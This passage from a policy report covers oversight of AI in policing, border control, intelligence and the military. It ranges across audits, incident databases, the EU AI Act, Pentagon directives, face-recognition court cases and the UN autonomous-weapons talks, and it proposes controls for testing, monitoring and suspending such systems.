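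Access to old test results is another weakness. The office relied on a contractor's database, and GAO reported that a halt to work on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. GAO made no formal recommendations but suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own database and whether the law should explicitly require oversight of weapons bought by the faster route. Congress had told the test office to report on the effects of the reorganisation, but the office missed the deadline and had still not submitted its report by May 2026.

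### What agencies forget when they buy AI

In April 2026 GAO published a review of 13 AI acquisitions by the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved. Like the ten Pentagon projects, the 13 acquisitions were not a representative sample, but they show in detail how an agency can find a failure and then lose what it learned.

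The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a model that assessed damage to buildings from aerial pictures. Its officials found that the model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They also expected it to be less accurate on images from regions missing from its training data, a form of distribution shift. They suggested improvements to the supplier but did not document them, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere in the country might never have learned of the problem. FEMA then kept the supplier for another 12 months. By February 2026 it had retired the system.

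The Department of Veterans Affairs retired a model that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. Officials kept no record of the lessons, although the department had several other AI projects for preventing suicide. Later buyers could have learned from this result, but people have little reason to write a report on a discontinued project.

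None of the four agencies had a policy requiring staff to collect such lessons. GAO recommended that each introduce one and send the lessons to a shared government database, and all four agreed.

Some contracts made failures hard to challenge. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the software quickly. Officials later found they could not hold suppliers to account for their weekly deliveries, and they are now adding performance measures before awarding the next contracts. FEMA bought a tool for writing disaster plans under an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, but the existing contract did not let officials require further testing after the purchase.

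Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed, including the Department of Commerce, had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after buying it. NIST staff said that no well-defined universal tests exist because AI services vary so much. That is a good reason not to expect one test for every system, but an agency can still test a damage model on pictures of the towns where it plans to use the model.

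### Police and intelligence oversight outside the United States

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit reviewed nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies, examining the data, privacy and computer security as well as the models. Only three met all its basic requirements. The police's Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where and when crime is likely, was one of the six that did not. The police had not checked it for bias, so they had no basis for saying its predictions were unbiased, though this doesn't establish that they were biased.

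Overseers also depend on agencies to tell them which systems the agencies use. In 2021 Canada's Privacy Commissioner reported on the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's use of Clearview AI, a company that built a face-search database from billions of pictures on the internet. The force first told the commissioner that it was not using the software. It later admitted that it was, then said publicly that its use was limited and mainly intended to help child victims of sexual exploitation. The commissioner found that the force could not satisfactorily account for most of its searches.

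British police inspectors learned much more about face searches. They found the confusion about corroboration because they could examine records and question the people who ran the searches. But the best British figures on how often the software is wrong came from the National Physical Laboratory's tests. An inspectorate without its own testers can find out whether officers follow the rules but may still know very little about the algorithm.

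Intelligence overseers often have strong powers of access:

| Country | Overseer | Access and technical help |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Can require access to agencies' systems; has a Technology Advisory Panel |
| Netherlands | Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) | Has direct access to the services' data |
| Canada | National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | Can see any information the agencies hold except Cabinet confidences |
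| Australia | Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security | Can compel documents and testimony and enter agencies' premises |

With these powers an overseer could sample a model's alerts and check them against what the agency later learned. However, these bodies mainly examine whether agencies act lawfully and properly. A model may pick out the wrong people even when the analyst has a valid warrant for every message it searches. An overseer would also need statisticians and engineers to check the alerts, and a right of access does not provide them.

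### Public incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents collect reports of failures from anywhere in the world. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors decide whether it describes harm or near-harm involving AI, and group reports of the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies more on software, which scans news articles for incidents.

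The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023, according to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. AI may have caused more harm that year, but people also used it more and journalists wrote about it more. The count doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the increase, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from it without knowing how often people used each system.

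Collecting cases from the news also distorts comparisons between types of use. Suppose that shops and police forces each make 1,000 harmful errors with face recognition in a year. If journalists report 5 percent of the shops' errors and 0.5 percent of the police's, the database will list 50 shop incidents and 5 police incidents. Police use will then look ten times safer than shop use.

Police and military errors are less likely to reach the news as AI incidents because outsiders, and even the people harmed, often don't know that anyone used AI. A database that relies on the news will therefore miss errors from classified uses that stay secret, and may list others years late. It could not have listed the Barisha strike as an AI incident until Maven's part in it became public more than six years later.

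News reports can also wrongly attribute failures to AI. Several of the drone-boat failures in US Navy tests, for example, seem to have come from faulty links between ordinary programs. Incident databases are still useful for learning what kinds of failure are possible. One well-documented wrongful arrest shows that a safeguard can fail, though not how often.

### Compulsory reports of car crashes

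American regulators have better records for automated driving because companies have to report crashes. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated-driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. They must do so even if they think the software was not at fault. An amendment in 2025 gave them five days to report the most serious crashes.

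This removes much of the selection bias in a news-based database. A company must report a crash even if no journalist noticed it or the company blames the other driver, and investigators can work out the cause later.

Compulsory reports can still be incomplete. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could obtain it only because it had other evidence and the power to punish misleading reports.

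NHTSA warns that the crash counts are not adjusted for how many vehicles each company has or how far they drive. A company with ten times as many cars on the road could report more crashes while being safer. Some manufacturers receive crash data automatically from their cars, while others may have to wait for a customer to complain.

If a company publishes its mileage, researchers can calculate its crash rate. In a 2025 study, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles with estimates for human drivers and found fewer crashes causing injuries. Waymo has an interest in this result, but outsiders can check its crashes against NHTSA's published reports.

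Crashes are much easier to count than the errors of a face search or a targeting model. A crash usually leaves damage and often a witness, so everyone involved knows it happened. When a detector misses a gun or an analyst accepts a false match, there may be no event to prompt anyone to file a report.

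## What laws, directives and courts require

American carmakers report crashes because a regulator can penalise them if they don't. Few security uses of AI carry a similar duty to report. The European Union has written detailed rules for police and border AI, but it has postponed most of them and exempted military use. The United States governs its autonomous weapons mainly through Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

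### What the EU AI Act covers

Article 2 of the AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This reflects the EU's treaties, which leave national security to the member states. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, not on the product or its owner. If an army lends its face-search software to the police, the Act covers the police use. It does not cover a model that finds vehicles for air strikes, even if a private company runs the model.

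In policing and border control, the Act's strictest duties apply to the "high-risk" systems listed in an annex. These include software that recognises people's faces at a distance, assesses the reliability of evidence, estimates a person's risk of offending or helps officials decide asylum claims. The annex does not mention gunshot detectors or software that predicts where crime will occur rather than who will commit it, so a supplier could probably sell either to a police force without meeting the high-risk requirements.

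Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lives, but sets no figure. Under Article 10, developers choosing training and testing data must take account of the place and setting where they intend the system to work. Under Article 13, the instructions must give the measured accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. A supplier that tested live face recognition only in bright sunshine would therefore have to warn buyers if it could foresee worse results at night.

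Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it (which the article calls "automation bias"), and disregard its output. For biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, which are the most likely to detain someone after a false match, if lawmakers consider the two-person rule disproportionate.

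The value of a second reviewer depends on how independent the two reviewers are. If each accepts 30 percent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept 9 percent. If both look at the same two photographs after the software has called them a match, they will often make the same mistake, and both could accept close to 30 percent. The Act requires separate checks but does not require the reviewers to use different evidence.

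Article 72 requires the supplier to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, which could reveal drift. Article 73 requires the supplier to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a wrongful arrest after a false match could qualify. But police forces do not have to give suppliers "sensitive operational data". A force that interpreted this phrase broadly could withhold the alerts and outcomes a supplier would need to notice its model getting worse.

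### The delay

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for uses listed in the annex, including policing and border control, now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate start on 2 August 2028.

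The postponement has a practical justification, because the technical standards meant to explain terms such as "appropriate" accuracy were behind schedule. But police forces are buying and using face recognition in the meantime. The Act as passed also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make some older systems comply, so a force may be able to run its existing software for years before the duties apply.

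Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding abduction victims, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. As Eurasia Review notes, police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely" on the system's output. This rules out an automatic arrest, but a force might argue that an officer who glanced at the two photographs and agreed with the software had added a second basis for the decision.

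### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, as well as those that attack only targets a person has chosen. Both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and a person does not have to approve every strike. A ship's defence against incoming missiles, for example, may need less human involvement than a drone searching a town.

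The directive's testing rules address brittleness fairly directly. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. For most fully autonomous weapons, senior officials review the plans before development and the results before troops receive the weapon. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent.

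If a system's operation changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again to check that its safety features still work. For ordinary software, engineers can do much of this by rerunning old tests. Rerunning them gives less assurance for a learned model, which can pass and still behave differently in situations those tests don't cover.

A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Formosa Deportiva, *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. That period ended in early September, and no revised version appears to be public. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) considers the lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap, and favours updating the Pentagon's definitions over replacing them. Those definitions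 determine which weapons receive a senior review.

### Thirty days to adopt a model

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy is mainly about speed. It requires the adoption of leading models within 30 days of release and created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring, according to War on the Rocks. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so the board appears able to waive its testing rules. There is no public sign that it has done so.

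Thirty days is too short to show that serious errors are rare. By the rule of three, even 5,000 independent trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 1,700. That would be good enough for a tool that drafts travel requests, but not for one that proposes hundreds of targets a day. But a new model may be more reliable than the one it replaces, and a year of testing would leave staff using the worse one. The strategy would be easier to defend if the deadline depended on what the model was for.

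The June memorandum, known as NSPM-11, repeats the one-month target. One of its four pillars is assurance, meaning that AI should be reliable, robust and controllable. The memorandum orders the development of standard testing methods, but War on the Rocks points out that it names no office to provide assurance and directs no money to it. It also orders the government to end contracts with companies that restrict how the Pentagon uses their technology. Elected governments have a good claim to decide how their armed forces use a tool, but a supplier's restriction may also reflect the conditions in which its model works, and officials who remove it would need their own tests.

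The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change. The doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which also carries the Bloomberg report. Humans currently initiate the actions, so they can prevent an error by doing nothing. With the systems the doctrine envisages, they would have to notice the error and intervene. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, as Mail.ru's *Bloomberg* reports, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

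A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September sets out ways to approve weapons for shooting down drones faster. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and approvers must use existing test results from other services, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Hegseth reissued the memo in November, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

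Sharing test results saves time and can spread knowledge of a weapon's faults. It can also lead approvers to accept results from a desert test for a weapon that will be used in a forest. Whether they do depends on how they interpret "same use" and "material change". If only new hardware or software counts as a change, different weather or a different kind of enemy drone would not trigger a new review.

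Another recent Pentagon rule is stricter about AI output. Since 8 September, developers have had to treat AI-written code as unverified input, get a person's approval for any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule covers only code, so it imposes no similar duty on an officer who receives a target from a model.

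### Federal police and intelligence agencies

Civilian federal agencies follow different rules, set out in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025 and which appears to remain in force. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them afterwards, train their operators, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and must stop using any system that does not meet these requirements unless a senior official grants a waiver.

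The memorandum would cover a federal agency that uses face recognition to identify suspects. It does not bind the state and local police who make most American arrests, and it excludes national-security systems. The Biden administration issued a separate framework for those systems in October 2024 that required testing and monitoring of high-impact uses. NSPM-11 now sets the Trump administration's policy on national-security systems, and it is unclear how much of the older framework still applies.

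### The Kentucky ruling

Where no statute sets a standard for face matches, American courts apply the Fourth Amendment, which requires police to have probable cause before they arrest someone. The facts of the Kentucky case *Osorio v. Kilmer* come mainly from *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an account of the ruling by the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in the city of Florence. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a security camera picture through face recognition software, which returned a police photograph and a Facebook profile. He concluded that the man was Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska.

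Kilmer wrote in his complaint for a warrant that he had found the photograph using "investigative tools" and that it matched the video. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and held him for about two weeks. Prosecutors dropped the charges that May because he had been at work in Nebraska when the man went to the bank. Kilmer's department had a policy that a face match could not establish probable cause without further investigation.

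On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also found good reason to believe that if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio, he would not have obtained the warrant. A judge who reads only that a detective used "investigative tools" does not know to ask about the software's error rates, and so cannot act as a check on it.

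Kilmer said a human had reviewed the match, because he had compared the pictures himself. But his comparison could not independently corroborate the match, since the software had chosen one picture for its resemblance to the other. Evidence that Osorio was in Kentucky that day could have corroborated it, and looking for that evidence might have led Kilmer to the alibi.

At Kilmer's request, the judge ruled on the written claims before either side produced evidence, and so had to treat Osorio's allegations as true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and no court has found that he broke the law. The judge also refused him qualified immunity at this stage, which protects officials from personal liability unless they violated a clearly established right. Kilmer may be able to appeal that refusal before a trial. A ruling by one federal trial judge does not bind other courts.

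In Ohio, a judge in a murder case held that a face match from Clearview's software was not probable cause, as Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* reports. The case, *Ohio v. Tolbert*, was before an appeals court in April 2026, and NACDL (2026), an association of criminal defence lawyers, filed a brief that month. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech.

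### The Detroit settlement

Detroit has more precise rules because of a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police wrongly arrested in 2020 after a false face match. Under the 2024 settlement, police may not put someone in a photo lineup based on a face match alone. They also may not seek an arrest warrant based only on a face match followed by a witness picking the same person from a lineup. According to Eurasia Review, detectives must also document independent, reliable evidence and have a supervisor review it.

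The lineup rule addresses a failure that a general requirement for corroboration could miss. If the software finds a man who looks very much like the robber, a witness who saw the robber will probably pick him out too, for the same reason. The match and the identification then look like two separate pieces of evidence, but both come from the same resemblance.

The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, said the settlement also requires an audit of cases since 2017 in which Detroit police used face recognition to obtain a warrant. The court can enforce the agreement for four years, until mid-2028. The settlement gives officers much clearer instructions than the Kentucky ruling does, but it covers only one city, and the police could weaken the policy once court enforcement ends.

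### British police

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's list of duties for police AI. Police forces rely on their general common-law powers, within the limits of human rights, data-protection and equality law. The leading case is *Bridges*, in which the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras.

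The court also found that the force had broken its duty under equality law, because it had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data confidential, but the judges held that this did not relieve the force of its duty. They held that having an officer check each match was not enough either, since people also make mistakes. British police forces therefore already have a legal duty to investigate one kind of model failure. The law does not set a maximum error rate or specify how forces should test for bias.

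The Home Office has consulted on a new framework for police face recognition and similar technology. In October 2026 it was still asking its scientific ethics advisers to examine how forces were introducing the technology, according to Eurasia Review.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has no protocol on autonomous weapons, but the general law of war applies to them. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

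A group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument on 4 September 2026. Earlier drafts had covered several ways that learned models fail. According to a UN transcript, one delegation said during the talks that the provisions on reliability, predictability and traceability were particularly important to it. It also supported those on automation bias and on legal reviews after modifications. A delegation asked for tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to another UN transcript.

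Human Rights Watch, which followed the talks, said the final text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, or how developers design these weapons, according to Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*. The same article, which draws on a Washington Post report, attributes much of this weakening to the United States and Russia. РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that the two countries also secured the removal of a requirement that a person verify AI-identified targets before a strike. The text still recognises that complying with the law of war requires human judgement and control, but a state could accept that principle without measuring how its weapons perform in conditions such as snow.

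The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Early on 21 November they gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. According to Anews, the experts are to recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference chose "develop" instead.

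The United States had proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. It argued that existing law is enough, that states can update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, according to Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*. The last argument is plausible, since a more precise weapon may miss fewer targets and hit fewer bystanders. But checking it requires error rates, and the United States has published very few.

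Russia was the most determined opponent of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the American delegation had looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*.

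Most states wanted to go further. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama sought a treaty within a year, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that backed a treaty during the conference. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a resolution calling for negotiations. IBTimes UK lists France and Germany among the states seeking a timetable for binding rules, but Antena 3 lists them among the opponents. The convention works by consensus, so a few objectors can block a large majority. Supporters could pursue a treaty through the General Assembly instead, but it would not bind countries that refused to join.

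The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest, according to Anews. The ICRC warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users probably won't know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where.

The ban on unpredictable weapons comes closer than the other proposals to dealing with brittleness, but it would be difficult to apply. A drone with a learned model may be predictable over open sea, where the only large objects are ships, but unpredictable in a city. A workable ban would therefore have to specify the conditions of use and how much testing is enough. States that keep their test results secret would also be unlikely to agree to inspections.

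### Failures that fall outside the rules

Even if every rule now in force or scheduled worked as intended, several of the failures in the evidence would remain outside them.

| Failure | Closest rule | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition misses a wanted person | AI Act logs of biometric searches | The minimum log covers only the images that led to a match |
| Most alerts are false because real targets are rare | AI Act duty to state accuracy | Suppliers can report errors per face scanned instead of per alert |
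| An operator catches a false alert in time | AI Act incident reports | A near miss is not a serious incident |
| An unchanged weapon meets new terrain or camouflage | Retesting under Directive 3000.09 | A change to the system triggers new tests, but a change in its surroundings may not |
| Models from different suppliers share a shortcut | AI Act monitoring by each supplier | No supplier has to compare its errors with a competitor's |

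The largest gap concerns software that advises on military targets but does not fire at them. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, and the Geneva talks concern weapons that attack without human intervention. The AI Act excludes military use, and the American budget office's memorandum excludes national-security systems. A language model that summarises intercepted messages for a targeting officer could fall outside all four.

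Suppose the model's summary falsely reports a meeting of commanders at a farmhouse, and the officer orders a strike there. The law of war requires the officer to take feasible steps to verify the target. But none of these four sets of rules requires anyone to test the summaries beforehand, to record that the officer relied on one or to report the error afterwards. Investigators might blame the officer for a careless decision and never find out that the summary was wrong about the meeting.

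## Oversight designed around the ways systems fail

Investigators could trace the false report of a meeting at the farmhouse only if the military had kept the model's summary, the intercepted messages behind it and a note that the officer relied on it. Keeping those records is one control designed around how learned models fail. Each kind of failure requires a control that would expose or contain it, someone responsible for that control, and some money or time to carry it out.

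### Changes in conditions

A test score is good evidence only about the conditions tested, so suppliers should have to list those conditions. For a truck detector, the list might include two deserts, one type of camera and a range of altitudes, all in daylight, with the error rate and number of labelled examples for each combination. Some developers already publish "model cards", which summarise a model's performance, limits and intended uses, and "datasheets", which describe where its data came from. GC REAIM considers these useful but insufficient for military systems. Commanders also need to know how a model performs under deception and electronic warfare, and need qualified staff to explain this to them.

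The buyer should then test the system with its own cameras in its own territory. The testers should not report to the officer who chose the product, because that officer has a reason to want it to pass. *Benchmark II*, a conference report by Afina and Mannsperger for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes three kinds of test. Reliability tests check the supplier's claims, robustness tests use inputs unlike the training data, and security tests look for ways to attack the system. Each kind needs different experts, and a good reliability result is only weak evidence that an enemy could not fool the system.

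The agency should test again when the place, sensor, population or model version changes. Labelling new examples is the main cost, but engineers can check an update to a system that gives yes-or-no answers more cheaply by running the old and new versions on the same 100,000 archived images. If the versions disagree on 500, people need to label only those 500, because wherever the versions agree they are either both right or both wrong. If the new version is right on 300 of the 500 and wrong on 200, it makes 100 fewer errors than the old one. The agency should still look at the 200, since 150 of them might come from one border crossing. This method cannot replace a local test in a new country, because the archive contains no images from there.

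### Errors that nobody notices

Someone has to compare a sample of the system's outputs with the truth, including cases where it raised no alert. An inspectorate or auditor should choose the sample so that the unit using the system cannot pick easy cases.

A simple random sample may not be enough to show how many targets a system misses. Suppose a system screens a million people a year and raises 1,000 alerts. An inspector checks 3,000 of the people it did not flag, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each, and finds no missed targets. By the rule of three, misses could still make up 0.1 percent of the unflagged cases, or about 1,000 people, as many as all the alerts.

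Inspectors can learn more by taking most of the sample from cases that scored just below the threshold, where many missed targets are likely to be. They should also take some cases with much lower scores, in case the model has rated some targets as clear non-matches. Adding volunteers to the watchlist measures misses more directly, though the volunteers need to resemble the people the agency is looking for.

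These checks have to continue for as long as the system is in use. Afina and Mannsperger describe a public-health prediction system that was accurate at first but later overestimated cases by 140 percent. Its users lost trust and eventually abandoned it. An armed force may never learn whether some of its targets were correctly identified, and it should report those as unknown instead of counting them as correct.

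### From a score to an arrest or a strike

A minister, police chief or military commander who answers to an oversight body should choose the threshold for alerts and give written reasons. The agency should also publish the share of alerts that are wrong, or give it to cleared overseers if the use is secret. These steps cost little money, and when the share is published, an official has to defend it publicly, even if it is uncomfortable to do so.

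Before an arrest, detention or strike, officers should record independent corroboration of the system's output. For a face match, this might be a fingerprint or proof of where the person was. For a language model's summary, an analyst should at least check it against the original message, although the message itself may be false. Corroboration takes time, and some suspects will escape. An exception for immediate danger is reasonable if someone outside the unit reviews each use afterwards.

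### Errors repeated at scale

The number of wrong outputs before anyone discovers a fault is roughly

outputs per hour × share that are wrong × hours until discovery

If a targeting team approves 80 targets an hour, 5 percent of them are wrong and the fault takes ten hours to discover, the team will approve 40 wrong targets in that time. At 30 an hour, it will approve 15. Halving either the pace or the time until discovery halves the number of wrong targets approved.

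Afina and Mannsperger describe a trading firm that installed an update on seven of its eight servers, with no automatic check that all eight had it. The result was catastrophic within 45 minutes. A security agency could limit such damage by updating one site first and waiting for results before updating the others.

It could also base the pace of approvals on how long checking takes. If an officer needs ten minutes to verify a target, four officers can approve at most 24 an hour, however many the software proposes. The commander should set this limit, and an inspector should check the logs for breaches. Some real targets will get away as a result. A ship's crew under missile attack cannot check each target this way, so the ship's defences need limits on area and duration instead.

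### Measuring the reviewers

An agency can plant errors to test whether its reviewers catch them. Airports already do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. For face search, the software would occasionally show an officer a match that the testers know is false, then reveal the test before the officer could act on it. In a military system, people could die if someone failed to remove a planted target, so armed forces should do this only in exercises.

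Measuring one reviewer fairly takes many planted errors. If a reviewer accepts 10 out of 50, the reviewer's true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 34 percent. An officer who sees 100 matches a week, 2 percent of them planted, would need 25 weeks to see 50. Measuring teams is therefore more practical, and it is also fairer if the purpose is to find out whether the job is possible. If most of a team accepts the planted errors, the agency should change the task or stop counting the review as a safeguard.

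People miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare, so planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. If it does, their measured results will be better than those of a team that never sees planted errors.

### Secrecy

An agency cannot check a model if its contract with the supplier does not allow it, as FEMA found with its disaster-planning tool. Contracts should give the agency and its overseers access to raw scores, version histories and test results, and the right to run their own tests. Suppliers have legitimate trade secrets, so some will charge more or refuse to bid.

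Overseers of secret systems also need engineers with security clearances. These engineers are scarce and expensive, so an inspectorate may have to share them with the auditor.

Operators are often the first to see a fault. GC REAIM encourages secure channels within the military chain of command for reporting malfunctions and misuse. DCAF suggests that oversight committees set up protection for whistleblowers. An agency needs both. A commander can fix a malfunction the same day, but an operator whose commander championed the system needs to be able to report problems to someone else.

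### Serious harm

When AI output has contributed to a death, a serious injury or a wrongful detention, the agency should have to report it to an outside body, even if the agency believes the software was right. American companies already have to report automated-car crashes on this basis. Investigators should be independent of both the unit that used the software and its supplier. They would need an audit trail like the one GC REAIM recommends, which records human interventions, model settings, training data, software patches and outputs.

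The inspectorate should have the power to suspend a system, with triggers set in advance, because an agency that relies on a system will find reasons to keep it running. Suspension can harm people the system was protecting, so it should cover only the affected site or use where possible, and staff should keep practising their fallback method.

### A border agency buys face recognition

Suppose a border agency wants cameras that compare passengers at its ferry ports with a watchlist. The figures in this example are invented. Five million foot passengers pass through the ports each year, and 100 of them are on the list.

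**Tender.** A supplier offers "99.9 percent accuracy". If this means a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the agency can expect about 5,000 false alerts a year. Even if the cameras catch 90 of the 100 wanted people, 98 percent of alerts will be wrong. The agency instead asks for a detection rate of at least 90 percent, with no more than half of alerts wrong. That allows 90 false alerts a year, or one per 55,600 passengers. The agency also requires access to logs and notice of every update.

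**Acceptance.** The cameras run silently at two ports that handle 4,000 foot passengers a day between them. Officers check passports as usual, and testers later use the passport records to identify false matches. With no false alerts, the test would need about 167,000 independent scans, which would take 42 days. One false alert occurs, so the test has to run for 66 days. The cameras recognise 190 of 200 volunteers on foot, but only 61 of 100 in cars. The head of the agency approves the system for foot passengers only, and forbids officers to detain anyone on the basis of a match without first comparing fingerprints.

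Once the cameras are in use, reviewers accept 12 of 60 planted false matches, or one in five. At that rate, about 18 of 90 false alerts a year would reach the fingerprint check. The agency must suspend the cameras at a port if the national total exceeds 15 false alerts in a month and that port accounts for most of them. With an average of 7.5 a month, the total would exceed 15 by chance about once in 18 years.

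**Suspension and withdrawal.** In the second year, a new ferry route brings passengers from a region whose people appear in few of the training images. The agency should have retested the system but did not. The next month there are 31 false alerts, most of them at the ferry port, and an officer skips the fingerprint check and holds a woman overnight. The agency reports the case, and the inspectorate suspends the cameras at the port. The supplier cannot fix the problem within six months, so the agency ends the contract.

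It tells officers the date the cameras will stop, deletes the stored faces of ordinary passengers and keeps the records that the woman's lawyers may need. Afina and Mannsperger report that this final stage has received far less attention than the others, although a retired system's records may still matter to an investigation.

| Overseer | What it would see | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Purpose, price, limit on wrong alerts, yearly totals, suspensions | A problem at one port hidden in the national total |
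| Inspectorate | Alert logs, sampled non-alerts, planted-error results, staff reports | Flaws in the supplier's training data, unless it has engineers |
| Auditor | Contract, test plan, raw test results, cost per wanted person found | Faults that arise after the audit |
| Court | The woman's match, the threshold, the missing fingerprint check | Other passengers with the same problem who never sued |

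The port's monthly figures show that the model had become much worse for a particular group of passengers. If the inspectorate had checked only whether officers followed the fingerprint rule, it would have blamed one officer instead.

### Proposals from four institutions

DCAF proposes different measures for different institutions. Defence ministries would publish impact assessments and reports on how their AI systems perform. Police, border and intelligence agencies would set up independent review panels, and oversight committees would create online platforms where citizens could report abuses. DCAF says its series does not promote specific policies, so these proposals are more a list of options than a programme. DCAF does not say which measures should come first in a country that can afford only two or three.

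*Artificial Intelligence and SSG/R* (2023), an earlier note by DCAF's advisory team, ISSAT, puts more weight on data-protection law and on the skills needed to buy and maintain AI. It warns that the risk of abuse is highest in countries where the rule of law is weak. Review panels in those countries may be staffed but lack the power to obtain system logs.

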